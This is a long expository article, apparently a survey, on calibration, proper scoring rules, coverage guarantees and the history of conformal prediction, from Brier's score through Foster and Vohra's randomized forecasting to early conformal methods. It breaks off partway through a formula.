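# Calibration and Statistical Guarantees for Machine-Learning Predictions

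## What calibration and coverage promise

Calibration and coverage are two standards for predictions made under uncertainty. Calibration means that events should happen about as often as forecast, so that, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. A method has 90% coverage if the sets of possible answers it produces contain the true answer nine times in ten. Statisticians apply both standards to weather forecasts, medical risk scores and machine-learning models. Both are measured by averaging over many predictions, so a method can meet them and still fail badly for particular people.

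### Probabilities that match frequencies

A model uses the known features of a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, to predict an unknown outcome. A probabilistic prediction assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, one number is enough, the probability of yes (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). A single such prediction is hard to fault. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the model may still have been right.

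Calibration gets around this by grouping. Take all the days with a 60% forecast, and rain should have fallen on 60% of them. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v$$

for every value $v$ that the model ever states. Here $x$ stands for the features of a case, $p(x)$ for the stated probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the left side is just the frequency of the event among cases with the same forecast. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give a version anyone could check by hand. Out of 50 days with a forecast between 70% and 80%, rain on 38 would be about right. Rain on only 20 would be a reason to distrust the forecaster.

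Calibration lets a user take a predicted probability at face value. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 0.1 units of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without one causes 0.9. Then the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu show that someone with only a calibrated forecast should apply this 10% rule directly to the stated probability, even if a better forecaster exists. With an uncalibrated forecast, the person would first have to work out how often it rains when the forecast is 10%.

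Two calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same event. One can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the other at 30%, because each groups tomorrow with a different set of days. A calibrated "60%" therefore describes how often it rains across a group of days, and the group depends on the forecaster.

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. Forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so analysts sort them into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and draw one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025), a study of models that flag risky software changes, explains that when a model states the probability that its own answer is right, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence and a point above it means underconfidence.

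Calibration error boils the diagram down to a number. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for a model that picks one answer from several:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, conf is the average probability that the model gave its chosen answers in that bin, and acc is the share of those answers that were right. For yes-or-no forecasts, the stated probability of the event and its observed frequency take their places. Say a forecaster makes 60 predictions of 20%, of which 15 come true (25%), and 40 predictions of 70%, of which 24 come true (60%). The gaps are 5 and 10 points, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Estimating this quantity from limited data is harder than the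 formula makes it look, partly because the result depends on the choice of bins.

### A score that rewards honesty

Low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day has a calibration error of zero, but the forecasts are no help in planning for a particular day. A useful score must also reward distinguishing rainy days from dry ones.

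The Brier score does this. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A forecast of 70% earns 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The squaring matters. Suppose the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

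The forecaster cannot affect the second term. The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ expects the best score from reporting $q$. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper when, as here, honest reporting is the only best choice.

Many natural-looking scores are not strictly proper. One is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, as Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. If an event has a true probability of 30% and the forecast is $p$, the expected absolute difference is $0.3 + 0.4p$, which is smallest at $p = 0$. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% would therefore get the best expected score by forecasting 0%.

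The leftover term $q(1-q)$ makes Brier scores lower on some prediction tasks than on others, regardless of who makes the forecasts. Hoessly simulated outcomes using risk models fitted to American health-survey data. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while forecasts of smoking that matched the true risk exactly had a median of 0.168. The worse forecasts scored better because only 7% of the people in the survey data had osteoporosis, while 26% smoked. A low Brier score is therefore not evidence of good calibration, and scores are comparable only on the same cases. Conversely, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models as forecasters on prediction-market questions, cautions that a low calibration error need not mean a small forecasting loss.

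### Calibration, accuracy and telling cases apart

Accuracy, in the everyday sense, is how often the model's top prediction is right. A model that assigns 50% confidence to its prediction for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and right half the time. If a model instead predicts every toss correctly but with only 60% confidence, it has perfect accuracy and a calibration error of 40 percentage points.

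Medical statisticians also assess discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to people who turn out to have the disease than to those who don't. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then be advised against advanced surgery.

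The same thing happens with models in real use. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models of ten-year heart-disease risk on 2 million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify for treatment under QRISK2 and 206 under the Framingham model.

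### Sets that contain the answer

A model can give a prediction set instead of a probability. The set is a list of possible answers or, for a quantity such as blood pressure, an interval. Bellotti and Zhao compare three kinds of output for a patient who has disease A, B, C or D. A basic model outputs "B". A probabilistic model outputs "B, with probability 75%", which helps if the 75% is calibrated. A set predictor outputs "B or D" at a 95% level, and the doctor can then order the test that distinguishes B from D.

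Coverage is the probability that the set contains the truth. Writing $C(X)$ for the set that the method produces from features $X$, and $Y$ for the true answer, a promise of coverage reads

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will tolerate, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. Conformal prediction, the main technique for keeping this promise, works with any model and, in its most common form, sets a threshold using a calibration set, meaning labelled examples kept out of training.

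Uninformative predictions can also achieve coverage. A set containing every possible answer always includes the correct one. For numerical predictions, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes a method that outputs the entire number line with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise. This method has exactly 90% coverage for every patient but gives no information about any of them. Coverage is therefore useful only if the sets are also small, much as calibration is useful only if the forecasts also vary.

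The guarantee also requires an assumption connecting old cases to new ones. The usual one is exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes informally as the idea that a sequence is "equally likely to appear in any order". Patient files drawn at random from a cabinet are exchangeable even if nobody puts them back between draws. Those draws aren't independent, so exchangeability does not require independence. Under exchangeability, a new patient is as likely as any earlier patient to be the one the model fits worst. Conformal prediction needs no other assumption about how the data arise, so statisticians call its guarantee distribution-free. The guarantee holds even for a terrible model, though such a model will tend to produce very large prediction sets.

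### What an average can hide

A model's prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage guarantee overall and still be wrong for every patient in a small group. Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients of a common type and 100 of a rare type, and the model gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for every common patient and for none of the rare ones, then 900 of the 1,000 sets are correct, and coverage is exactly 90%.

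The clinic promised marginal coverage, which averages over all the cases that might arise. The rare patients would want conditional coverage, which is coverage for cases with given features: $\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1 - \alpha$ for each $x$. Here, conditional coverage is 100% for one type of patient and 0% for the other. These numbers are extreme, but Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that conformal intervals can systematically cover one subgroup too rarely and another more often than promised.

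Probabilities can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the clinic tells all 1,000 patients that their risk of a complication is 20%, when half have a 35% risk and half have a 5% risk. About 175 people in the first half and 25 in the second will have the complication, 200 in all, so the 20% is perfectly calibrated. The reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal. Yet no patient has a 20% risk. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* makes the general point that the risk among people who share a prediction can differ from the risk among people who share the same features. This difference affects treatment. If a drug is worth taking above a 10% risk, the clinic gives it to the 500 low-risk patients, who don't need it. If it is worth taking above a 30% risk, the 500 high-risk patients, who do need it, go without.

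The Brier score would only partly have caught this. Predicting 20% for everyone has an expected score of 0.16, while predicting each patient's true risk of 35% or 5% has an expected score of 0.1375, so comparing the scores identifies the better model if somebody has already built it. The 0.16 alone doesn't reveal the problem, because the expected score would be the same if every patient really had a 20% risk.

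The hidden group's poor coverage shows in the overall figure when the mix of patients changes. If the clinic becomes a referral centre and half of its patients are now of the rare type, overall coverage falls from 90% to 50%, even though the model is the same. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to set up a guarantee and the data to which it is applied. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a credit-scoring model built on older, mostly male cardholders and then used on applicants who are younger and more often female. Populations also drift over time. In the 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it overestimated risk and gave predictions that were too extreme.

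### Whom the promise is for

The meaning of any such guarantee depends on what it averages over. In the clinic example, the average is over all patients. It could instead be taken within each group, so that the common and rare types each get 90% coverage, though coverage could still be poor for a smaller group within the rare type. The average could also be taken over time, in which case a clinic with the same number of patients every day could miss the right diagnosis for all of them for 36 days in a row and still report 90% coverage for the year.

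Marginal coverage also averages over the draw of the calibration set. A clinic sets its threshold once, using one batch of past patients, so its true coverage may be above or below the average over all the batches it might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much coverage varies for the most common form of conformal prediction. If patients are independent and no two calibration scores tie, a 90% method calibrated on 99 patients has a true coverage that varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 patients, the standard deviation is about 1 point. This variation is tolerable, but *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) stresses that the marginal guarantee alone doesn't keep it this small. A method that covered every patient after nine out of ten draws of the data, and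 no patients after the tenth, would satisfy the same 90% guarantee.

All of these are average-case guarantees, which hold on average over a stated population or period but may fail in individual cases. A worst-case guarantee holds for every member of a stated class, such as every group on a list or every possible sequence of outcomes. One guarantee can combine both kinds. For example, promising 90% to both types of patient is a worst-case guarantee over types and an average-case guarantee over the patients within each type. Van Calster and colleagues call the strictest version strong calibration, where the predicted risk is right for every possible combination of features, and they consider it a "utopic goal".

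How strong a guarantee the clinic needs depends on who chooses the worst case. Often nobody does, and it arises because a rare patient walks in or a neighbouring hospital changes its referral policy. It may be chosen by an auditor who searches the records for the group with the most errors, and who will find a bad one more easily when there are more groups to search. Or it may be chosen by an opponent who sees each forecast before picking the outcome, like a fraudster who knows which transactions a bank's model classifies as safe. A guarantee that holds against such an opponent also covers the rare patient, but it generally requires larger prediction sets, vaguer probabilities or more data.

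## Calibration from 1950 to 1998, from weather forecasts to an adversary

### A score in three parts

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He complained that grading schemes led forecasters into "hedging", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would earn good marks than to work out the weather. His score used squared error, which removed that incentive. The first results included a series of 85 rain forecasts, in which it rained on only half of the occasions to which forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more. Brier attributed some of the early criticism of his score to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with confidence.

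Brier also considered a forecaster who cannot tell which days are more likely to have rain. If it rains on three occasions out of ten, this forecaster does best by saying 30% every time. Brier's paper gives this forecast a score of 0.42, twice the 0.21 it would get on the scale used here, because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".

A single score doesn't show why one forecaster beats another. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms. Suppose a forecaster says $p_k$ on $n_k$ of the $n$ days, and it rains on a fraction $o_k$ of those days and on a fraction $\bar{o}$ of all days. Then

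$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a squared form of calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is high when rain is much more common after some forecasts than after others. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains.

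Three forecasters each give a probability of rain for the same 100 days, 30 of which are rainy. Anna says 30% every day. Ben says 60% on 40 days, of which 24 are rainy, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are rainy. Carl gives the same forecasts as Ben, except that he says 80% where Ben says 60%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
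| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Carl | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.166 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution, and Carl comfortably beats her despite being miscalibrated. Carl's fault is also easier to fix, since anyone with his record can replace each "80%" with "60%" and get Ben's forecasts. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can repair reliability but not resolution, so no relabelling of Anna's single forecast would help her.

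Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the terms are differences between scores. Reliability is how much recalibrating would improve Carl's score (0.166 − 0.15), and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant one (0.21 − 0.15). This makes it easy to replace the constant forecast with a harder benchmark. Siegert scored 27 years of European summer temperature forecasts with a relative of the Brier score that works for quantities. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 degrees against a forecast that used the previous summer's temperature, because summers had been getting warmer and even a crude forecast could pick up the trend.

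### A Bayesian who is certain of being calibrated

Brier and Murphy graded forecasters after the event. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked what forecasters should expect of their own calibration. His forecaster is a coherent Bayesian. Coherent means that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so no set of bets at those odds guarantees the forecaster a loss. Bayesian here means that each day's forecast is the probability of rain given everything the forecaster has learned so far.

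Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The theorem covers not only days with a 30% forecast but also days selected by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows when making the forecast, such as "days after a rainy day". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must believe with probability one that the gap between the frequency of rain and the average forecast on those days approaches zero.

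The proof treats forecasts as fair bets. By the forecaster's own lights, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast averages zero each day, whatever has happened before, because the forecast *is* the expected outcome. Choosing days is then like choosing which fair bets to take, and no system for choosing fair bets produces a steady profit. To make this precise, Dawid divides the error on the first chosen day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3 and so on, and adds them up. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the expected square of the running total never exceeds

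$$\frac14\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41.$$

A running total of fair bets whose spread stays bounded like this converges to a limit (the martingale convergence theorem). Because the weighted total converges, a standard lemma implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

None of this constrains the actual weather. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, mentions a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of none on even-numbered days. That person is coherent but will soon be badly wrong. Dawid gives a milder case, in which a forecaster believes that days are independent and starts out treating every rate of rain as equally likely. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, the forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, so 3 rainy days in 10 lead to a forecast of 33%. If the overall frequency of rain converges, the forecasts converge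 to it and pass an ordinary calibration check. But if rain comes in spells, the forecaster keeps announcing the overall rate on days after rain, when the true frequency is higher. The forecaster had given this outcome probability zero.

Dawid found that disturbing because a coherent forecaster gives zero probability to being poorly calibrated in the long run, yet poor calibration happens, and people commonly hold that a rational person shouldn't give zero probability to anything that might happen. A coherent forecaster who has seen rain follow only 20% of a long run of "30%" forecasts still cannot justify switching to 20%, because the 30% already takes the whole record into account. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat statistical software, and drop them when they fail, even though doing so is incoherent. Kadane was less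 troubled. He argued that no one can write down in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, and that no finite run of days can contradict a claim about an infinite one.

The theorem also requires that forecasters learn how earlier events turned out. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without this feedback, forecasters should expect to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent.

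### Weather that defeats every fixed rule

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, which would justify the certainty. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out in one page. Oakes let the chance of rain depend on the forecast so that the two never agree. When the forecast is 80%, for example, it rains with probability 20%, so in the long run it rains on 20% of the days with that forecast.

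*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) gives a deterministic version, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain is therefore 100% if that forecast is below 50% and zero otherwise. Every group is off by at least 50 percentage points, so the calibration error is at least that large, however long the forecaster continues and however the forecasts use the past.

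Switching between forecasts on either side of the threshold doesn't help. If a forecaster alternates between 49% and 50%, the average forecast is 49.5% and it rains on half of the days, so the forecasts look excellent overall. But it rains on every 49% day and on no 50% day. The philosopher Gordon Belot notes that every forecasting system fails even a very weak standard on some possible sequence of weather. That standard only requires the forecasts to match the frequency of rain on the system's "50% or more" days and on its "below 50%" days.

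The example depends on the forecaster being predictable. If a fixed rule turns past weather into tomorrow's forecast, an opponent who controls the weather can run the rule before choosing tomorrow's weather.

### Forecasting at random

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, made forecasts unpredictable by drawing each one at random, with odds that depend on the past. They proved that a forecaster can choose these odds so that the forecasts are calibrated in the long run against any sequence of weather, including one that an opponent chooses day by day. The result needs no assumption about the weather, not even exchangeability. Guarantees of this type came to prediction sets much later, in work on changing data. The paper appeared seven years after a 1991 technical report because, according to Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many journals rejected it without review on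 the grounds that it "cannot be true".

Randomness helps the forecaster by keeping the opponent from knowing the forecast in advance. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each evening to choose between a 45% and a 55% chance of rain. The opponent wants rain on the 45% days and sunshine on the 55% days, but must choose the weather without knowing how the coin fell. The share of rainy days is therefore roughly the same in both groups. If that share is half, each group is off by only 5 percentage points. If the opponent makes it rain more often, the forecaster can see this in the record and raise both numbers.

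### Hart's proof

Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995 and wrote it out in full in a 2023 paper. He sets up a game that lasts $T$ days. Each day a "rainmaker" chooses rain or no rain, and the forecaster chooses one of $N$ forecasts, spaced evenly at $\frac{1}{2N}, \frac{3}{2N}, \dots, \frac{2N-1}{2N}$. With $N = 10$ these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Both players remember all earlier choices and may randomize. The forecaster's loss at the end of the game is the calibration error, averaged over the forecasts used.

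Hart first supposes that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, but not the results of any dice the rainmaker rolls. The forecaster can then work out each day's true chance of rain, $p_t$, and announce the nearest of the $N$ allowed forecasts. Rounding moves a forecast by at most $1/(2N)$, so it adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the calibration error.

The rest of the error is luck, since it won't rain at exactly the true rate. Consider the days on which the forecaster said $d$, and suppose there are $n(d)$ of them. On each, the outcome minus $p_t$ has mean zero given the past and a variance of at most 1/4. These deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and their sum is typically no bigger than $\frac12\sqrt{n(d)}$. The total over all $N$ forecasts is largest when the days are spread evenly, with $T/N$ days for each forecast. Dividing by $T$ to get an average per day gives

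$$\frac{1}{T}\cdot N \cdot \frac12\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}} = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}},$$

and this is at most $1/(2N)$ once $T \ge N^3$. Rounding and luck together come to at most $1/N$.

To remove the assumption that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, Hart uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games with finitely many strategies. Suppose that for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected error to $1/N$ or less. Then a single randomized strategy keeps it to $1/N$ or less against all of them. This step is valid in games with finitely many strategies where the players may randomize, but not in general. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The number of strategies is finite here because the forecasts lie on a grid and the number of days is fixed. The 50% rule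 shows that the step can fail without randomization.

The forecaster can therefore keep the expected calibration error to at most 10 percentage points over 1,000 days, a little under three years. Under the same bound, keeping it to 1 point takes a million days, or about 2,700 years. The bound applies to the expected error, so an unlucky run of draws can produce a larger error.

The rainmaker may know the forecaster's method and all past weather and forecasts, and so may also know the probability that the forecaster will draw each number tomorrow. The only restriction is that the rainmaker must choose the weather before seeing the number drawn. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, stress that if the rainmaker sees the number first, the error can stay large forever, just as it does for a forecaster who never randomizes.

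Hart's argument proves that a good strategy exists but does not construct one. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an explicit strategy that is simple enough to run by hand. The forecaster records how often it has rained after each allowed forecast. If that frequency is within the tolerance for one of the forecasts, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise, it must have rained too often after some forecast and too seldom after the next higher one, and the forecaster picks between those two at random.

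Gupta and Ramdas show that, because the two numbers are neighbours, the forecaster can announce both and needs no randomness. The forecaster says, for instance, "between 35% and 45%", and the tally counts the end nearer to the outcome, which is 45% if it rains and 35% if it doesn't. The error exceeds the tolerance by at most $m/T$, where $m$ is the number of allowed forecasts. With ten allowed forecasts and a tolerance of 5 points, the error after 1,000 days is therefore at most 6 points. However, the forecast is vaguer and the way of marking it is more lenient.

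### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually state the rates for the cumulative error, which is the average error multiplied by the number of days, $T$. Hart's average error of $T^{-1/3}$ becomes a cumulative error of $T^{2/3}$, the classical bound. If an independent fair coin flip decides each day's weather, every forecaster has a cumulative error of at least order $T^{1/2}$. In 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised this lower bound by showing that an opponent can force a cumulative error of order $T^{0.528}$, or an average error of order $T^{-0.472}$.

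The $T^{2/3}$ upper bound on cumulative calibration error did not improve for more than two decades. In 2025, Dagan and colleagues proved that some exponent below 2/3 is possible, but they did not calculate one. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^{2/3}* gave the first explicit exponent, showing that the cumulative error need only grow like $T^{0.662942288}$.

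Both improvements rely on a board game that Qiao and Valiant invented and Dagan and colleagues extended. The board is a row of cells, each representing a narrow range of probabilities. One player points at an empty cell, and the other fills it with a plus or a minus. A plus means it has rained too often after that forecast, and a minus means it has rained too seldom. Before filling the cell, the second player may erase any pluses to its right and any minuses to its left. These removals represent a correction that a forecaster can make. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a 60% forecast, and tomorrow's true chance of rain is 50%. Forecasting 60% again will tend to reduce that excess. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error that a forecaster can guarantee. Dai and Fishelson found a better way to play and a more efficient translation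 from the game back to forecasts.

In practice the gain is tiny. Over a million days, ignoring constants, the classical bound gives a cumulative error of 10,000, the new one about 9,500, and the lower bound about 1,500. The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is more interesting, because nobody knows where the true exponent lies between 0.528 and 0.663.

These rates are for a forecaster who wants the error to vanish. Gupta and Ramdas show that if the forecaster instead fixes a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points, the expected error beyond it can shrink faster, like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and that no randomized forecaster can guarantee a better rate. Error within the tolerance can still persist. V'yugin proved that if the different values a forecaster uses are always at least $\Delta$ apart, an opponent can repeatedly force an error of $\Delta/4$ or more. A forecaster who uses only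 multiples of 10% therefore can't guarantee that the error stays below 2.5 points.

### Whether calibration shows knowledge

Anna needed little skill to be calibrated with her constant 30% forecast, but she did need to know the climate. Foster and Vohra's forecaster doesn't need to know even the climate. Foster and Hart (2023) conclude in *Calibeating* that a calibration test can't identify an expert, since anyone can pass it by running a known procedure without using any knowledge of the weather.

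Hart's proof gives little reason to think that a stricter test would expose a forecaster who knows nothing. It guarantees such a forecaster an expected error of at most $1/N$ after $N^3$ days, which is the same guarantee it gives a forecaster who knows each day's true chance of rain and rounds it to the grid. Hart also shows that the rounding forecaster can't do much better in general, because reaching an error of $1/N$ takes on the order of $N^3$ days when the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

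Randomizing can also let a forecaster pass other kinds of test. V'yugin sets out a proof in which a sceptic tests the forecaster by betting against the forecasts, starting with limited capital and never going into debt. The forecaster fails if the sceptic's winnings grow without limit. Almost any statistical test can be expressed as a betting strategy of this kind, including a check on days after rain or on Tuesdays. If the sceptic has to announce each day's betting plan before the forecaster draws a number, the forecaster can always keep the winnings bounded by randomizing. The proof again uses the minimax theorem. V'yugin's own contribution is to show that the forecaster must use an ever finer grid of probabilities, because the sceptic can win if the grid stays coarse.

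These results concern only what passing a calibration test shows. A forecaster who fails one over a long run still has a fault to correct. Foster and Hart say calibration remains a useful property, but they object to treating it as proof of expertise.

For that purpose they recommend the Brier score, which no forecasting procedure can bring to zero for every possible sequence of weather. If each day is an independent fair coin toss, no forecaster can expect a long-run score below 0.25. A lower score on real weather requires some grasp of its patterns. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0. Another who says 50% every day is also calibrated but scores 0.25. A third who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days is miscalibrated by 25 points every day but scores 0.0625,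 much better than the forecaster who always says 50%.

To isolate the forecaster's expertise, Foster and Hart combine two of Murphy's terms. They define refinement as uncertainty minus resolution, which is the variance of the weather among days with the same forecast. The Brier score is refinement plus reliability. A forecaster who sorts days into groups with similar weather gets a low refinement, even if the probabilities given to those groups are wrong. In the alternating climate, the 75%-and-25% forecaster has the wrong probabilities but a refinement of zero, because all days with the same forecast have the same weather.

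### Beating a rival's score

A knowledgeable forecaster who switched to Foster and Vohra's procedure would gain calibration but no longer use that knowledge. Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can have both. In hindsight this is easy, because if it rained on 40% of the days that the forecaster labelled 70%, changing the label to 40% lowers the Brier score on those days by $0.3^2 = 0.09$. But the 40% is known only after the last day, and the frequency may change before then.

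Foster and Hart's method makes this correction day by day. The forecaster looks up the earlier days on which the rival gave the same forecast as today and announces the frequency of rain on those days. Foster and Hart prove that this "calibeats" the rival, which means that the forecaster's Brier score is lower than the rival's by at least the rival's reliability term, up to an error that shrinks to zero over time. The result holds for any weather and any rival, even if the two are coordinated against the forecaster, and the method needs no randomness.

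If the rival uses $b$ different forecasts, the error after $t$ days is at most $b(\ln t + 1)/t$. For a rival who uses the eleven multiples of 10%, this bound is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. A rival whose forecasts are all off by 30 percentage points has a reliability term of 0.09, so the method is guaranteed to be ahead within about three years. If the forecasts are off by 10 points, the reliability term is 0.01 and the guarantee takes more than 27 years to apply, though the method may take the lead much sooner if the weather is not the worst case.

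The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated themselves, so someone else could calibeat them in turn. To prevent this, Foster and Hart give a second procedure, which uses randomization again and is both calibrated and guaranteed to calibeat the rival. They also extend the method to several rivals. One way is to group days by the combination of forecasts that the rivals gave, so that "Ben says 60% and Carl says 80%" becomes a single label. Two rivals with eleven possible forecasts each can produce 121 combinations, so a forecaster using the simple method needs far more days to estimate the frequency of rain for each.

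Beating a rival is a harder test than calibration, but a forecaster can sometimes pass it without knowing anything about the weather. The calibeating forecaster does this by using the rival's sorting of the days and correcting the labels, which is enough to beat Carl, who sorts well but labels badly. Ben sorts equally well, but his labels are already correct, and Foster and Hart show that no method can guarantee a score below a rival's refinement. To beat Ben by a clear margin over a long run, a forecaster would have to distinguish between days that Ben treats as the same.

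## The invention of conformal prediction, 1998 to 2012

### Trying out every answer

Foster and Vohra's forecaster assumes nothing about the weather, but its forecasts become calibrated only over a long run of days. In 1998, the year their paper appeared, three researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, published a method that gives a guarantee for the very next prediction, provided that new cases resemble old ones.

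The three were Alex Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik. Vapnik had developed the support-vector machine, a classifier that worked well in practice but gave no usable estimate of how far to trust a particular answer. Gammerman complained in his inaugural lecture, which appears in *Machine Learning* (2025), that this kind of learning gives a "black and white" picture with no "grey" area. Vovk had studied under the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and worked on what it means for a finite sequence to look random. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025), Vovk recalls that he hadn't taken the assumption of independent data seriously until he met Vapnik, who often relied on it without mentioning it.

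A support-vector machine separates two classes with a boundary. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples nearest the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and there are usually few of them. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) used this fact to perform transduction, which means judging a new case directly without first stating a general rule.

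Suppose a new image shows either a 2 or a 7. Their method fits a support vector machine twice, first with the image added to the training examples as a "2" and then with it added as a "7". Suppose the image is a support vector only when labeled "7", and only 5% of the examples in that second fit are support vectors. Then either the image is not a 7 or an event with a 5% chance has occurred, because under exchangeability every example is equally likely to have come last. The method therefore predicts "2" with 95% confidence.

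Gammerman and colleagues trained the method on 800 images of digits from US mail and tested it on 100 more. It made five errors and left one image undecided, while an ordinary support-vector machine made one error. The problems arose when an image was a support vector under both labels. The method then chose the label that gave higher confidence, which is the one that produces more support vectors and is usually wrong. So the researchers kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used their own method only to assign confidence, which was between 88% and 92%. The ordinary machine's one error was among six images for which both labels looked implausible.

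An example either is or isn't a support vector, so the 1998 method did not distinguish slightly odd images from very odd ones. Vovk dates conformal prediction proper to a 1999 paper he wrote with Gammerman and Craig Saunders. That paper allowed any nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse an example fits with the rest.

Statisticians now call the resulting method full conformal prediction. For each candidate answer $y$, it adds the new case to the $n$ known examples with the label $y$, trains the model on all $n+1$, and gives each example a score $S_i^y$. It then calculates

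$$p^y = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i^y \ge S_{n+1}^y\}}{n+1},$$

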